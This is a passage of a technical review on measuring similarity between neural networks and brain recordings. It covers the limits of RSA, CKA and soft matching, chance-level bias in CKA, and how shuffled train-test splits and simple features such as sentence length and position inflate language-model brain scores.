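Every distance is the same in both models, so RSA and CKA are exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Yet unit $u$ outputs 0 for both English code and French prose. Its correlation with $a$ is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, and no unit in the second model has a higher correlation with $a$.

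The second model still distinguishes code from prose, because $a$ can be recovered as $(u-v)/\sqrt2$. But RSA and CKA give the same scores whether a model's units represent code and French separately or two blends of them. A perfect score on either measure therefore can't support a claim about individual features, such as the claim that a model's unit for code has a counterpart in some patch of cortex.

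The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 64 filters, many of which detect edges much as V1 neurons do. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) applied a random rotation to the filters, and hardly any edge detectors were left. CKA and Procrustes distance still rate the original and rotated filters as identical.

### Scores that depend on single units

Khosla and Williams wanted a score that ignores the order of the units but not rotation. If two networks have equally many units, one can pair them off so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible. For networks of different sizes, soft matching lets each unit divide its weight among several partners:

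$$s(X,Y)=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight on the pair $(x_i, y_j)$. Every unit in a network gets the same total weight, and all the weights sum to 1. The two models above score 0.71.

The equal weights in soft matching prevent an error that arises in a simpler method, which pairs each unit with its best match in the other network even if several units share that match. Khosla and Williams illustrate the error with two uncorrelated three-unit networks and a third network that contains all six units. The simpler method gives each small network a perfect score against the large one, whereas soft matching gives 0.5. The simpler method tends to give perfect scores against any wide network.

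| Change to one system | RSA (distances), CKA, Procrustes | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply everything by a constant | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply one unit by a constant | Score changes | No effect |
| Rotate the activation space | No effect | Score changes |

A score like this lets researchers test whether the units of a network are special or just one set of axes among many. Khosla and Williams rotated one image network step by step and compared it with another at each step. Similarity fell as the rotation grew, even between networks with different architectures or training images, so independently trained networks had arrived at partly the same units. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. According to *Partially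 canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), they found that in both vision and hearing, the axes of networks and of sensory cortex match across systems better than randomly rotated axes do.

De Varda and colleagues then tested 12 language models. For each voxel in the language network of people reading sentences, they picked the one model unit that correlated best with it, and scored the pair on passages they had held back. The average correlation was 0.065 in one fMRI experiment and 0.071 in another. After a random rotation, which mixes the model's units together, the averages fell to 0.054 and 0.052, with a drop for all 12 models in both experiments. Comparisons between language models gave 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after. The individual units therefore matter, but most of the score remains after rotation, even on a measure built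 around single units. The best rotation they found also scored higher than the original units for every model, which is why they call the axes only "partially canonical".

It is a little surprising that the units matter at all, because de Varda and colleagues used the residual stream, whose axes one can rotate without changing what the model computes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the constraints of a task produce privileged axes. But according to de Varda and colleagues, the existing theory relies on a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, and the residual stream has none. The preference for the original axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which sets the step size for each weight separately.

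Stricter scores can also separate hypotheses that looser ones can't. Khosla and Williams compared four object-recognition networks with three streams of the human visual cortex. Regression gave much the same ranking for every stream. Soft matching scored the ventral stream, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects, highest, and within that stream it scored convolutional networks above transformers. Most people in the field would have expected these soft-matching results, so they are reassuring but not independent proof that the measure is right.

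A model can predict neurons' responses well even when its units respond differently from those neurons. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a network trained to predict how neurons in the mouse visual system respond to video, which it does reasonably well. They arranged the network's units by how each unit responded to moving patterns. Neurons in mouse V1 form a continuum when arranged this way, but units in the network's readout stage, just before the output, formed separate clusters with nearly identical responses inside each. The output stage was continuous again, but many of its units responded only briefly, unlike the neurons recorded in V1.

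### The same features in different mixtures

Soft matching has the opposite weakness, because it can miss features that two systems share. Under superposition, a unit can carry a mixture of features, and two networks may mix the same features differently. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate how much this lowers the correlation between matched units. If one network gives each feature its own unit and the other mixes $m$ features equally in each unit, the best match has a correlation of $1/\sqrt m$. This is 0.71 for two features, as in the example, and 0.58 for three.

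One test used small networks trained to squeeze 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks that differed only in their random seed mixed their shared features differently. After sparse autoencoders separated the features, the soft-matching score rose sharply for 16 and 32 neurons but fell for 8, probably because those two networks had few features in common. In real image networks, the score rose in the deep layers but fell in an intermediate layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network. Autoencoder features also improved regression predictions of human fMRI responses, by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for a vision transformer.

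Longon and colleagues concede that the autoencoders may be constructing new representations rather than uncovering hidden ones. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds find partly different features, so some disagreement between two sets of autoencoder features may come from the autoencoders themselves.

RSA and CKA suffer from superposition too. According to Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, two systems that encode the same $F$ features in $m$ units each, through unrelated random mixtures, score about

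$$\frac{m}{m+F}$$

on both measures. The formula assumes independent features of equal strength. With 2,304 units and 16,384 features, the sizes of a Gemma-2-2b layer and its autoencoder dictionary, it gives 0.12 for two systems with identical features. In simulations, pairs that shared only some of their features could outscore pairs that shared all of them, if the second kind were more compressed. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two systems represent different things.

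### Confounds, strong components and stray points

High scores can also be misleading. Marin Dujmović and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category, and the network learned to rely on that pixel. The researchers had chosen the positions so that categories far apart in another system's geometry also had pixels far apart. RSA then gave a high score between the two systems, although they used entirely different information. Natural stimuli can contain similar confounds by accident. If the sentences about tools in an experiment happen to be shorter than those about people, a system that registers only length will partly reproduce the geometry of one that registers meaning.

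A second problem is that CKA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. Suppose a brain area's responses have one component with a variance of 10 and ten components with a variance of 1 each, and a model reproduces only the first. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+10\times1^2}}=0.95$$

although the model lacks ten of the eleven components and half of the total variance. Procrustes distance is less forgiving: it comes to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1.41. Nathan Cloos and colleagues exploited this in 2024. They started from random data and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys. CKA could reach high values before the data encoded the variables of the monkeys' task in the way the recordings did. They also found no single threshold for a "good" score, since it depended on both the measure and the dataset.

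Real networks may well have such lopsided variance. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that networks represent easy features more strongly than difficult ones, partly because of how learning proceeds and partly because a nonlinear feature can take several forms. Two systems could then get a high similarity score by sharing only the easy features. The paper gives the same warning about comparisons between two people or two animals, which researchers often use to set the highest score they expect a model to reach.

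Finally, a few unusual stimuli can determine the score. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that moving a small subset of points can change CKA drastically while hardly affecting what the network does. The size of the effect can be calculated from the formula. For 1,000 points spread evenly over 100 dimensions, moving one point in an exact copy to ten times the typical distance from the centre lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.7. Moving it to a hundred times the typical distance lowers CKA to 0.02. Moving the same point far out in two unrelated datasets would instead push their CKA towards 1. This matters for language models because their first token often has an activation vector orders of magnitude longer than the rest. De Varda and colleagues left that token out because it inflated their results.

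### The score of unrelated data

Data with nothing in common should score zero, but with CKA they don't. To see why, shuffle the rows of $Y$ so that each stimulus is paired with the response to some other one. Let $t_X$ and $t_Y$ be the sums of the diagonals of $K_X$ and $K_Y$. Because of the centring, all the entries of $K_Y$ add up to zero. Averaged over every possible shuffle, its diagonal entries are therefore $t_Y/n$ and the others are $-t_Y/(n(n-1))$. Putting these into the numerator of CKA gives

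$$\frac{t_Xt_Y}{n}+\frac{t_Xt_Y}{n(n-1)}=\frac{t_Xt_Y}{n-1}$$

Shuffling leaves the denominator alone, so the average score is

$$\frac{t_X\,t_Y}{(n-1)\lVert K_X\rVert_F\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}=\frac{\sqrt{r_Xr_Y}}{n-1},\qquad r=\frac{t^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}$$

$r$ is an effective number of dimensions. It equals $k$ if the data have $k$ dimensions of equal variance, and is smaller if a few dimensions dominate. Two unrelated datasets, each with $k$ dimensions of equal variance, score $k/(n-1)$, or roughly $k/n$. Geometrically, $n$ stimuli span a space of about $n$ dimensions, and two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of it overlap by about $k/n$.

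For random noise with $d$ units in each system and $n$ stimuli, the formula gives about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when there are as many units as stimuli and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. Brain data are usually in this range, with thousands of voxels and a few hundred stimuli. Alex Murphy and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary CKA could approach its maximum for independent random data, and that shuffling real brain recordings barely changed their score against a network. They recommend a corrected version that leaves out the diagonals. RSA avoids this bias because it uses only pairs of different stimuli and its correlation subtracts the average, so shuffled data score zero on average.

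### The Platonic representation hypothesis after recalibration

This bias matters for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues based this on their finding that similarity between vision and language models rose with the models' capability.

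*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with matching texts. More capable models tend to be wider and to have more layers. Width raises the score even for unrelated data. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so a deeper model has more chances to get a high score by chance.

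Their correction deals with both problems. They shuffle the texts, apply the same shuffle to all layers, and record the highest score again. After many repetitions, the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero, $\tau$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. After this correction, the correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. It stayed at about 0.85 for a third measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

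*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network for each model (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also rose with capability after correction. When the lengths of the shared links also had to agree closely, the trend flattened for both this measure and shared neighbours. The trend therefore seems to depend mainly on whether a measure uses exact distances, rather than on whether it is local or global.

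The global measure is less global than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may largely explain why the two measures correlate at 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

Superposition is a rival explanation for the original trend. Liu, Issa and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their features less, which would raise raw similarity even if the features stayed the same. None of these studies used brain recordings. Models that learn from pictures and descriptions of the same world could also place the same items close together even if they work very differently inside.

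### A language model trained to match fMRI

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) applied the shuffling test to a model trained to resemble the brain. The fMRI data came from people who read 627 sentences in a scanner. Rahbar pooled the voxels of the language network across participants and reduced them to 128 principal components. He then trained Pythia models on the same sentences, adding $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ to the next-token prediction loss to raise the CKA between each model's sixth layer and the fMRI data. He computed this term on batches of 16 sentences.

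In the 160-million-parameter model, CKA with the fMRI data was 0.10 after training on text alone and 0.34 after training with both goals. Rahbar estimated a ceiling of 0.54 by splitting the participants into two groups, building a target from each and comparing the two targets. The model trained with both goals seems to have reached more than 60 percent of that ceiling.

Then he repeated the training with broken targets, either shuffling the fMRI responses so that each sentence came with the response to a different one, or replacing them with random noise. Both models still reached 0.31 against the real fMRI data, so the correct pairing of sentences and brain responses had added only 0.03. In models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, training on broken targets gave scores of 0.34 and 0.36, and the real targets added 0.07 and 0.06. These additions were small but statistically reliable.

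Rahbar also compared the targets with each other, leaving the model out. The real target and its shuffled version had a CKA of 0.204. For $k=128$ and $n=627$, the chance formula gives

$$\frac{k}{n}=\frac{128}{627}=0.204$$

With 32, 64 and 256 components, the scores again matched $k/n$ to within about 1 percent. Rahbar reports this as an empirical regularity. The derivation above explains it, provided the components have nearly equal variance. It also explains why his noise target scored slightly lower, at 0.186. The variance of random noise is never exactly equal in every direction, so its effective number of dimensions is about 106 rather than 128, which gives $\sqrt{128\times106}/626 = 0.186$.

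The model trained on text alone scored 0.10, so 0.204 is not a floor for the model's scores. A layer whose activity varies mostly along a few directions has a small $r$ and a lower chance score. The ceiling of 0.54 comes from comparing two targets of the kind that 0.204 applies to, so it includes some chance overlap, and "60 percent of the ceiling" doesn't mean 60 percent of the real signal.

Small batches are a likely reason that a model trained on shuffled responses moves towards the real ones. With 128 dimensions and only 16 sentences, the formula for noise gives a CKA of about $128/(16+128)=0.89$ between unrelated data. The model could therefore meet most of the training goal by spreading its activity over many dimensions, regardless of which response was paired with which sentence. This would also raise its score against the real responses.

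Rahbar measured all the models' CKA scores on the 627 sentences they had been trained on, including the 0.10 of the model trained on text alone, the 0.34, and the scores of the models with broken targets. Comparing the models is still fair, because he treated them all alike. But the scores show how far training moved the models on those sentences, not whether they would resemble the brain on new ones. Even the extra 0.03 could be partly memorised. This caveat doesn't apply to the ceiling or the comparisons between targets, because they involve no trained model.

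He also tested whether the brain data had improved the model's grammar, using pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. The 160-million-parameter model chose the correct sentence in 74.5 percent of pairs after training on the real fMRI data, 74.2 percent after training on shuffled data, and 74.1 percent after training on text alone. The differences were not statistically significant.

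## Predicting brain recordings, and what inflates the score

Rahbar adjusted a language model to make it resemble brain recordings. Most studies leave the model unchanged and fit a regression, called an encoding model, from its activations to the recordings. If the encoding model predicts recordings it was not fitted to, the language model's activations and the brain's responses have something in common, though it may be something as simple as sentence length.

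### From a text to a brain score

A person in a scanner reads or hears a text, and researchers run the same text through the model and save one layer's activations. They then have to align the two records, because the model has activations for every token, while the scanner takes one measurement every 1.5 to 2 seconds, which covers roughly five to eight tokens of speech. Researchers pool the tokens in each interval by averaging them, adding them up or keeping only the last one. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, compared such methods on three sets of recordings from people listening to stories. Keeping only the last token gave the lowest scores on all three, probably because it discards the other words. Since the blood signal lags behind neural activity, they also gave the regression that predicts the recordings the activations from several earlier intervals. In two of the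 datasets, scores stopped improving once the activations reached back 9 to 12 seconds.

The regression treats each voxel separately. Let $y$ hold the voxel's responses in the training data and $X$ the pooled activations, with one row per response. Ridge regression, the standard choice, looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the regression could fit the training data exactly, including the noise, because there are often more weights than data points. A layer of GPT2-XL, the 2019 OpenAI model at the centre of this dispute, has 1,600 units, and an experiment may have only a few hundred sentences.

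The researchers then apply the weights to the activations for held-out text and compute the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual responses. Even a perfect model would not reach 1, because the recordings are noisy. If a repeatable signal makes up a share $\rho$ of the variance, the highest expected correlation is $\sqrt\rho$, the noise ceiling. Many studies divide $r$ by this ceiling, average over voxels and people, and report the result for the best-scoring layer.

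Dividing by the ceiling makes small correlations look large. If the ceiling is 0.32, about 10 percent of the variance is repeatable, so a model that scores 100 percent still leaves about 90 percent unpredicted. Dividing by the ceiling is a fair way to account for noise, but an extra 0.03 in the raw correlation, whatever its source, then adds almost ten percentage points to the score.

### Forty-three models and a score of 100 percent

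Brain-Score is a benchmark platform that ranks artificial networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. It began in 2018 with object recognition and later added language. Binhuraib and colleagues point out that each of its benchmarks fixes every choice in the procedure, including the context length and which layer is used. This makes models comparable, but a flaw in a benchmark then affects the whole ranking.

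The study that did most to popularise brain scores for language came from some of the same researchers. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 models, from static word vectors (one fixed vector per word, whatever the context) to recurrent networks and transformers. They used three existing datasets, restricted to voxels or electrodes that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords:

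| Dataset | People | Material | Responses | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI) | 10 | 168 short passages, read one sentence at a time | 627 sentences | 0.32 |
| Fedorenko2016 (electrodes on the brain) | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read word by word | 416 words | 0.17 |
| Blank2014 (fMRI) | 5 | 8 stories, heard | 1,317 two-second intervals | 0.20 |

GPT2-XL did best overall. It scored close to 100 percent on the first two datasets and 32 percent on the third. The raw correlations were about 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06.

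Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores ($r=0.44$), whereas performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, made no difference. Transformers that read from left to right, like GPT2-XL, did better than bidirectional ones, which see the words on both sides. GPT2-XL scored about 51 percent even before training, with random weights. To check whether any large set of random features would do as well, they tested random word vectors of the same size, which scored below 15 percent on average. They concluded that the human language system is optimised for prediction, and that the transformer's architecture contributes to the match with the brain.

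### Test sentences with neighbours in the training data

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three datasets. They first object that the original study used shuffled splits, which assign each response to the training or test set at random. The first and third sentences of a passage could therefore be in the training set while the second was in the test set. Contiguous splits keep each passage, sentence or story entirely within one set.

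This matters because brain responses that are close in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose that a fifth of the variance in a voxel is common to all four sentences of a passage, perhaps because the reader was more alert at the time, and that the rest varies independently. A predictor that ignores the text can guess the response to one sentence by averaging the responses to the other three. The correlation between guess and truth is

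$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2+0.8/3}}\approx0.29$$

which is close to the ceiling of 0.32 for the Pereira data. If the whole passage is in the test set, there is nothing to average, and the correlation drops to zero.

Hadidi and colleagues built a predictor of this kind and called it the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model, or OASM. It starts with one column per response, containing a one for that response and zeros elsewhere, and then blurs the ones into neighbouring columns within the same passage. For two passages of two sentences each, the features might be

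$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0&0\\0&0&0.8&0.2\\0&0&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the feature matrix represents a sentence. Rows are similar within a passage and perpendicular across passages. The features contain no information about the words, only about which responses are neighbours. With contiguous splits, the columns for a test passage are all zero during training, so the regression can't fit weights for them and can only predict the average response.

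With shuffled splits, OASM predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets, with all three pooling methods, and with or without a ridge penalty. GPT2-XL never did significantly better. With contiguous splits, OASM necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-XL's correlation also fell but stayed significantly above zero, so its predictions don't depend only on closeness in time.

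Two predictors can do equally well by predicting different things, so Hadidi and colleagues also measured how much of GPT2-XL's success OASM could account for. They fitted a regression on both sets of features together and computed

$$\Omega=1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{OASM}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in held-out data. If GPT2-XL alone explains 4 percent, OASM 3.5 percent and both together 4.3 percent, GPT2-XL adds 0.8 points to OASM, and $\Omega$ is 80 percent. The real figures, under shuffled splits, were over 80 percent for Pereira2018, over 50 percent for Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100 percent for Blank2014.

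Some of that four fifths of the predicted signal could still be related to language, because sentences in a passage share a topic as well as a moment in time, and a response to the topic would also make their recordings alike. Hadidi and colleagues say that these datasets can't separate the effects of topic and timing. But a benchmark on which a predictor given no words does as well as GPT2-XL can't show that GPT2-XL processes language as people do.

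### Results that changed with the split

Shuffling raises some scores more than others, so it distorts comparisons between layers and models. In the Pereira data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers did best with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on the pooling method. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would therefore have picked from among the layers that score nearly the worst with contiguous splits. The pattern across layers also reversed for Blank2014 under two of the three pooling methods. It stayed broadly the same for Fedorenko2016, probably because electrodes record faster signals that are less alike from one moment to the next.

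Hadidi and colleagues then compared 44 models, including most of those in the original study, using contiguous splits. Left-to-right transformers no longer did consistently better than bidirectional ones or recurrent networks. Part of their earlier advantage came from how the tokens in each sentence were pooled. In the Pereira data, even with contiguous splits, keeping only the last token of each sentence made the left-to-right model significantly better in 51 percent of pairings with a bidirectional model. With averaging or summing, that figure fell below 10 percent. This is probably because only the last token in a left-to-right model can draw on the whole sentence, whereas every token in a bidirectional model can, so the last one doesn't have to summarise the rest.

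The link with next-word prediction also disappeared once the comparison left out static word vectors. Those models predict both words and brains poorly, so including them can create a correlation even if there is none among the other models. Among the 34 models that use context, next-word prediction and brain prediction had no significant correlation in any of the three datasets. Models that did well on one dataset also didn't tend to do well on another, except in one of nine comparisons. The original study had taken agreement between the datasets as evidence that its scores were not specific to any one of them, but leakage affected all three and could also have made them agree.

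### Length, position and single words

Contiguous splits remove one source of inflation, but test passages can still share features with training passages that any model picks up and that have little to do with language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, examined two such features in the Pereira data: the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, from first to fourth.

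Sentence length and position explain why untrained models succeed. GPT2-XL's feed-forward layers use a function called GELU, which shrinks negative inputs almost to zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. If the inputs are random with mean 0 and variance 1, the outputs have a mean of about 0.28. Summing the outputs over a sentence's tokens gives about 2.8 on average for 10 tokens and 5.6 for 20, so the sum encodes the sentence's length. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector to each token according to its place in the text. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same place in different passages get similar activations.

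Feghhi and colleagues found that length and position accounted for 98 percent of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in one of the two Pereira experiments and 100 percent in the other. Hadidi and colleagues later accounted for more than 98 percent in all three datasets, using position and word rate (the number of words per measurement). Adding the untrained model to these features didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or region. In these datasets, an untrained transformer's brain score is therefore not evidence that its architecture is brain-like.

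For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity. The table gives the percentage of variance explained in each Pereira experiment. Each row reports the best combination of the named features with any features from the rows above that help.

| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| Static word vectors | 2.48 | 3.95 |
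| Separate vectors for each sense of a word | 2.60 | 3.98 |
| Sentence structure | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| GPT2-XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |
| *GPT2-XL on its own* | *3.15* | *3.71* |

In the smaller experiment, position, length and static word vectors did better than GPT2-XL. In the larger one, GPT2-XL did modestly better than all the simpler features together. The row for sentence structure is not fully independent of GPT2-XL, because Feghhi and colleagues made those features by averaging the model's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar and different words. The features without any sentence structure provide a stronger result, since they accounted for 81 and 90 percent of what GPT2-XL explained.

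Hadidi and colleagues found similar results for the trained model. Position, word rate and GloVe word vectors accounted for over 85 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in Pereira2018. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80 percent in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100 percent in Blank2014. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved the prediction in about 3 percent of voxels in Pereira2018, 5 percent of electrodes in Fedorenko2016 and none of the regions in Blank2014. Three other language models gave similar results.

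The figure for Blank2014 is the least informative of these. Feghhi and colleagues found that, with contiguous splits, GPT2-XL did not predict any of the 60 regions significantly better than a constant would, so "nearly 100 percent" is a share of almost no predictive power. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that $\Omega$ becomes unstable in this case.

The other percentages may be somewhat too high. A regression with 1,600 extra features and a few hundred noisy responses will overfit to some degree, even with a penalty, and this lowers $R^2_{\text{both}}$. Suppose that GPT2-XL explains 4 percent of the variance, the simple features explain 3 percent, and both together would explain 5 percent with unlimited data. The true $\Omega$ is then 50 percent, but if overfitting cuts the joint figure to 4.3 percent, the estimate rises to 68 percent. Hadidi and colleagues list overfitting as a limitation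 and reduce it by giving small and large feature sets separate penalties.

Word position may be more than a confound. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises steadily from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who recorded it took this as a sign of the brain building up the sentence's meaning. If they were right, a feature that encodes word position captures part of the process that language models are supposed to match. Hadidi and colleagues accept that position may stand for real linguistic content here. But a steady ramp would score nearly as well as GPT2-XL, so we can't tell from the model's score whether it matches the brain's build-up of meaning or only word position.

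### How far the criticism reaches

The paper was debated publicly before it appeared in *Nature Communications*. In his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct", but worried that readers would take it as an indictment of the whole field. He listed work from several laboratories, including those of Alexander Huth, Jean-Rémi King and Uri Hasson (with whom Nastase has worked), that used contiguous splits or tested on a separate story. A count in the published paper supports him, as only one of 28 studies that used other datasets had shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues write that their study should not be read "as a blanket critique of the field".

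Nastase also objected that the three datasets are small and odd. Isolated sentences and short passages give a language model little context to use, and five or ten people are few. In larger samples, some of the original findings do hold. Charlotte Caucheteux and King found the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction in fMRI recordings of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95. Richard Antonello and Huth found it in a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories. So the failure to replicate concerns the original datasets. Hadidi and colleagues agree, and describe the wider evidence on this link as mixed but leaning positive. (A link between the two abilities is still not proof that the brain works by prediction. Antonello and Huth reported theirs in a paper that argues for a different explanation.)

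His third point is that the choice of voxels might suit simple features unusually well. The test that identifies the language network favours voxels that are strongly active for any sentence, whereas an encoding model needs voxels whose activity varies from one sentence to the next. Hadidi and colleagues used the same voxels as the original study, which is right for a re-analysis, and they list this choice as a limitation.

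Binhuraib and colleagues repeated the comparison of splits on two larger datasets, with recordings of 18 people who heard a 56-minute story and 49 who heard *The Little Prince*. Shuffled splits again gave much higher scores than contiguous ones, and discarding the responses next to each boundary lowered scores a little further, so leakage is not limited to the original data. But with proper splits, language models still predicted the language network better than word rate, static word vectors or speech models did in all three datasets the team tried.

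*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) defends brain scores more directly, using the 243-sentence Pereira experiment. Reducing the fMRI data to 50 principal components left the main results intact, so they don't depend on the large number of voxels. Three transformers trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23. Removing information about word position from the text models lowered their scores by up to 0.4.

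The protein result shows that not every large transformer scores well, but it doesn't resolve the objections about leakage and simple features. A protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids, so it can't represent English words or recognise that two sentences share a topic. A text model can do both, so it can give neighbouring sentences similar activations, which inflates the score when shuffled splits put those sentences in both the training and test sets. Parra describes five 80/20 splits but doesn't say whether passages stayed whole. Removing position information would lower the score if models need word order to represent a sentence, but also if position is itself a large part of what they predict. Parra also finds that left-to-right models do better than bidirectional ones, but averages all tokens for the left-to-right models and uses a single special token for the bidirectional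 ones. Given Hadidi and colleagues' results on pooling, that comparison needs repeating with the same method for both.

### Controls before interpretation

The first requirement is a test set separated in time from the training data. Holding back a whole story is safer than holding back part of one. Some recent studies go further, such as *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026), which describes encoding models fitted on two films and tested on a third. When there is only one long recording, as in *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026), researchers can divide it into a few long blocks. Even with a separate test story, the opening can be a problem, because Antonello and colleagues found that the fMRI signal drifts with position during roughly the first 100 seconds of a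 story. They left those seconds out of the test.

A predictor that contains only timing information, such as OASM, shows whether the train-test split has prevented leakage. Binhuraib and colleagues use another, in which the similarity of moments $i$ and $j$ is $\exp(-|i-j|/\ell)$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades as the moments get further apart. If such features predict the test data, the model's score includes leakage. A related check, the circular shift, slides the model's activations along the recording and moves the part that runs past the end back to the start. The activations stay as smooth as before but no longer line up with the right words.

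Simpler explanations for the score should go into the same regression as the model's features, not only be tested separately. Two predictors with the same score may overlap completely or not at all, and a joint regression is needed to tell which. The usual simpler predictors are word rate, sentence length, position, sound features for spoken text and static word vectors. Nastase notes that many fMRI studies have included some of these since 2016, but Hadidi and colleagues found that few had considered position. An untrained copy of the model is also useful, because whatever it predicts can't come from learning.

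Researchers should choose the layer, the pooling method and $\lambda$ on data other than the test set. Otherwise, a model with 48 layers has 48 chances to fit the test set's noise. Hadidi and colleagues picked the layer on test data, as the original study had, but they also picked OASM's setting from 48 options. The results hardly changed when they used separate validation data instead.

Controls can also be too strict. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) compared eight small language models with up to nine kinds of control on three datasets of electrical and magnetic brain recordings. Only 67 of 432 combinations of model, layer and other settings passed, but each had to beat the strongest of its controls. If nine controls are equally good apart from independent random errors, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations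 above their average, so a model that is slightly better than every control could still lose. The average correlations before any control were also tiny, at 0.006 or less, and not distinguishable from zero. The result is therefore a weak test of what language models can predict, though a good illustration of how many positive scores disappear under controls.

The same problems affect decoding, which predicts text from brain recordings. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) identifies three ways the format of the input can reveal how long a word or sentence lasts. When these were present, decoders often did at least as well on random noise as on real recordings taken from outside the skull. Running noise through the whole procedure is an easy test that would also suit encoding studies.

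By these standards, the brain prediction for NeuroCogMap's parcels is fairly sound, since Sun and colleagues tested it on a held-out story. Squaring their correlations gives a rough idea of how much the parcels' result could overlap with simple features. The parcels explain about 16.6 percent of the variance. Word rate and static word vectors together explain at most about 4 percent, so they could account for no more than a quarter of the parcels' result. Neither covers position in the story, which a joint regression would still need to include.

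## What a sound prediction score shows about shared organisation

If a prediction score survives every control, including those for leakage and word rate, then the model's activations contain information that varies with the brain's response, and a weighted sum of units can extract it. Whether the two systems are organised alike is a separate question. Vision researchers have argued over it for longer than language researchers because they had high scores first.

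### Prediction and mechanism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that a good prediction score is no evidence of a shared mechanism. In an example they borrow from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, but it has no gears, and nobody could learn about gears from the accuracy of its predictions.

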